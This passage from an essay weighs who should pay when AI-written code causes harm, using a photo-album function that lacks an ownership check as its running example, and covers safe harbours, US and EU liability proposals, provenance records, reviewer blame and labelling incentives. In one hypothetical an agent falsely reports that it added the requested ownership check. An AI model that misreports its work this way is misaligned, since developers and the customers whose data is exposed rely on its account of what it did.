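One proposal is to hold the person who submits the code fully responsible, as the rules of many open source projects already do. This works well for accountability, because everyone knows whom to ask about the album function. But it would work badly for compensation, because a developer might be able to cover one family's €600 but not $400,000, and the company that set the pace of work would have less reason to pay for tests.

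One proposal is strict liability for software producers, with a safe harbour that protects those who follow secure development practices. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 called for a law along these lines and for limits on producers' ability to disclaim liability by contract. James Dempsey, who writes on cybersecurity law, has suggested basing liability on flaws in the product and the safe harbour on the process used to develop it.

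The result for the family would depend on which practices the safe harbour required. If it required only peer review and an automated scan, the photo company might qualify, because a colleague approved the code and a general scanner would probably have missed the flaw. The family would then get nothing from the company. If it also required tests of whether one customer can reach another's data, the company would not qualify and would have to pay. A safe harbour gives producers certainty, but it moves the remaining losses to people who could do little to prevent them, apart from keeping backups.

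In September 2025 the US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law the companies that develop them. It would also restrict contract terms that limit those companies' liability, which could weaken the caps described above. But a claimant would still have to show that a defect in the agent caused the album's deletion, and the vendor would point to the developer's edits and the colleague's approval.

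The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants with that kind of problem by letting courts presume in some cases, once a claimant had proved the defendant's fault, that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal might not have covered the album function anyway. Its recitals left out damage that follows from a person's own assessment and action when the AI system only supplied information or advice, and the vendor could have argued that a developer who edits and submits code is making such an assessment.

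A law or contract could instead divide the loss according to provenance records. The simplest method, dividing by lines written, would be arbitrary. The agent's share of the album function's 40 lines was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on how the records treated edits, and reformatting could bring it to zero. The vendor's part of a €600 payment for the same missing check could therefore be €600, €480, €300 or nothing.

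Dividing the loss by what each party did would be fairer. If the developer asked for an ownership check and the agent falsely reported adding one, most of the loss could go to the vendor. If nobody mentioned ownership, the company could bear more of it. This requires the session transcript, and the side that controls the transcript might have a reason to get rid of it. A rule could presume that a missing record would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it.

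Mandatory provenance would require every producer to record AI authorship. It could help the company find other functions written by the same agent and give courts better evidence for applying the other proposals, but it would not determine who pays the family, and it would not have added the missing check. All producers would bear the cost, including those whose code never harms anyone, so a rule limited to code that handles logins, payments and stored personal data would be easier to justify.

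### When a signature absorbs the blame

Most of these proposals depend on a person who approved the code. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that such people can become a "moral crumple zone". In her account, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

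One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in that situation.

A reviewer who has to approve 4,000 lines a day is in a similar position. The reviewer's name is on the album function, but nobody could expect them to have thought about all of it. Amazon similarly put the emphasis on a person when it called its outages "user error".

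The main reply is that somebody has to be answerable, and a model can't be. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) imagines a developer telling a judge that the LLM wrote the bug. The judge answers that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court can't send an LLM to prison. Seemann, a software developer, expects courts to assign responsibility without much regard for how people now produce software, though he doesn't claim this is fair.

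Seemann also questions whether signing off on code requires reading it. The programmer Robert C. Martin wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read his agents' code and relied on tests and other automatic checks instead, though Seemann notes that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach. Seemann argues that code review was never foolproof, so an automated process only has to produce fewer serious errors than human review, though he doesn't claim that it already does.

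Tests can fail in the same way as reading, as the album function shows. Seemann points out that the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write tests before the code, is leaving out a test. If neither the developer nor the agent thinks of testing the function with a stranger's ordinary account, it passes every test. Tests do have an advantage over reading because, once the company has written a test for that case, it runs on every later change, however fast the agent works.

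The need for somebody to be answerable is a good argument for holding the company responsible, but a weaker one for blaming the individual who signed. Seemann compares the situation with Tesla's driver assistance system, which Denmark approved in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains ultimately responsible. That condition is reasonable only if the driver can notice a problem and take over. Similarly, a reviewer would need enough time to read the risky parts, access to the test results, and the authority to stop a release without being penalised for the delay.

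### What each rule does to honest labelling

Liability rules can also change the records they depend on, because they give people reasons to add or omit labels for AI-written code.

| Rule | Reason to label | Reason to mislabel or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter fully responsible | Reviewers know where to look | A label may suggest that the submitter never read the code |
| Producer liable, with a safe harbour | Records can help prove that the process was followed | If AI code needs extra checks, calling it human avoids them |
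| Vendor liable | A label supports a claim against the vendor | People may label their own mistakes as AI-written |
| Loss divided by records | A label reduces the company's share | The company gains by overstating AI's part, and the vendor by overstating human edits |
| Mandatory provenance | Producers avoid a penalty | The work of labelling is certain and discovery is unlikely |

Vendor liability could lead developers to label too much code as AI-assisted, the opposite of the Linux kernel's problem, where contributors left labels out. A developer whose employer could recover money for AI mistakes would have a reason to label even code typed by hand. AI detectors couldn't settle the resulting disputes, since they do poorly on files that people and models both wrote.

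A penalty works only if somebody can detect the breach. If a false or missing label carries a fine of $10,000 and the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected cost is $100, which is too little to deter a company that would lose $400,000 of insurance cover by disclosing that it used an AI agent.

Automatic records limit such calculations because the tool writes the label before anyone knows whether the code has a bug. They would be more reliable if the vendor and the customer each kept a signed copy, since comparing the two could reveal a change to either one.

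In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can often avoid a penalty. A similar rule for software could stop insurers and courts from treating an honest AI label as evidence of carelessness in itself. The rule should not protect everything in the transcript, though, because then the wedding photographer could not show that the developer had ignored the agent's warning.
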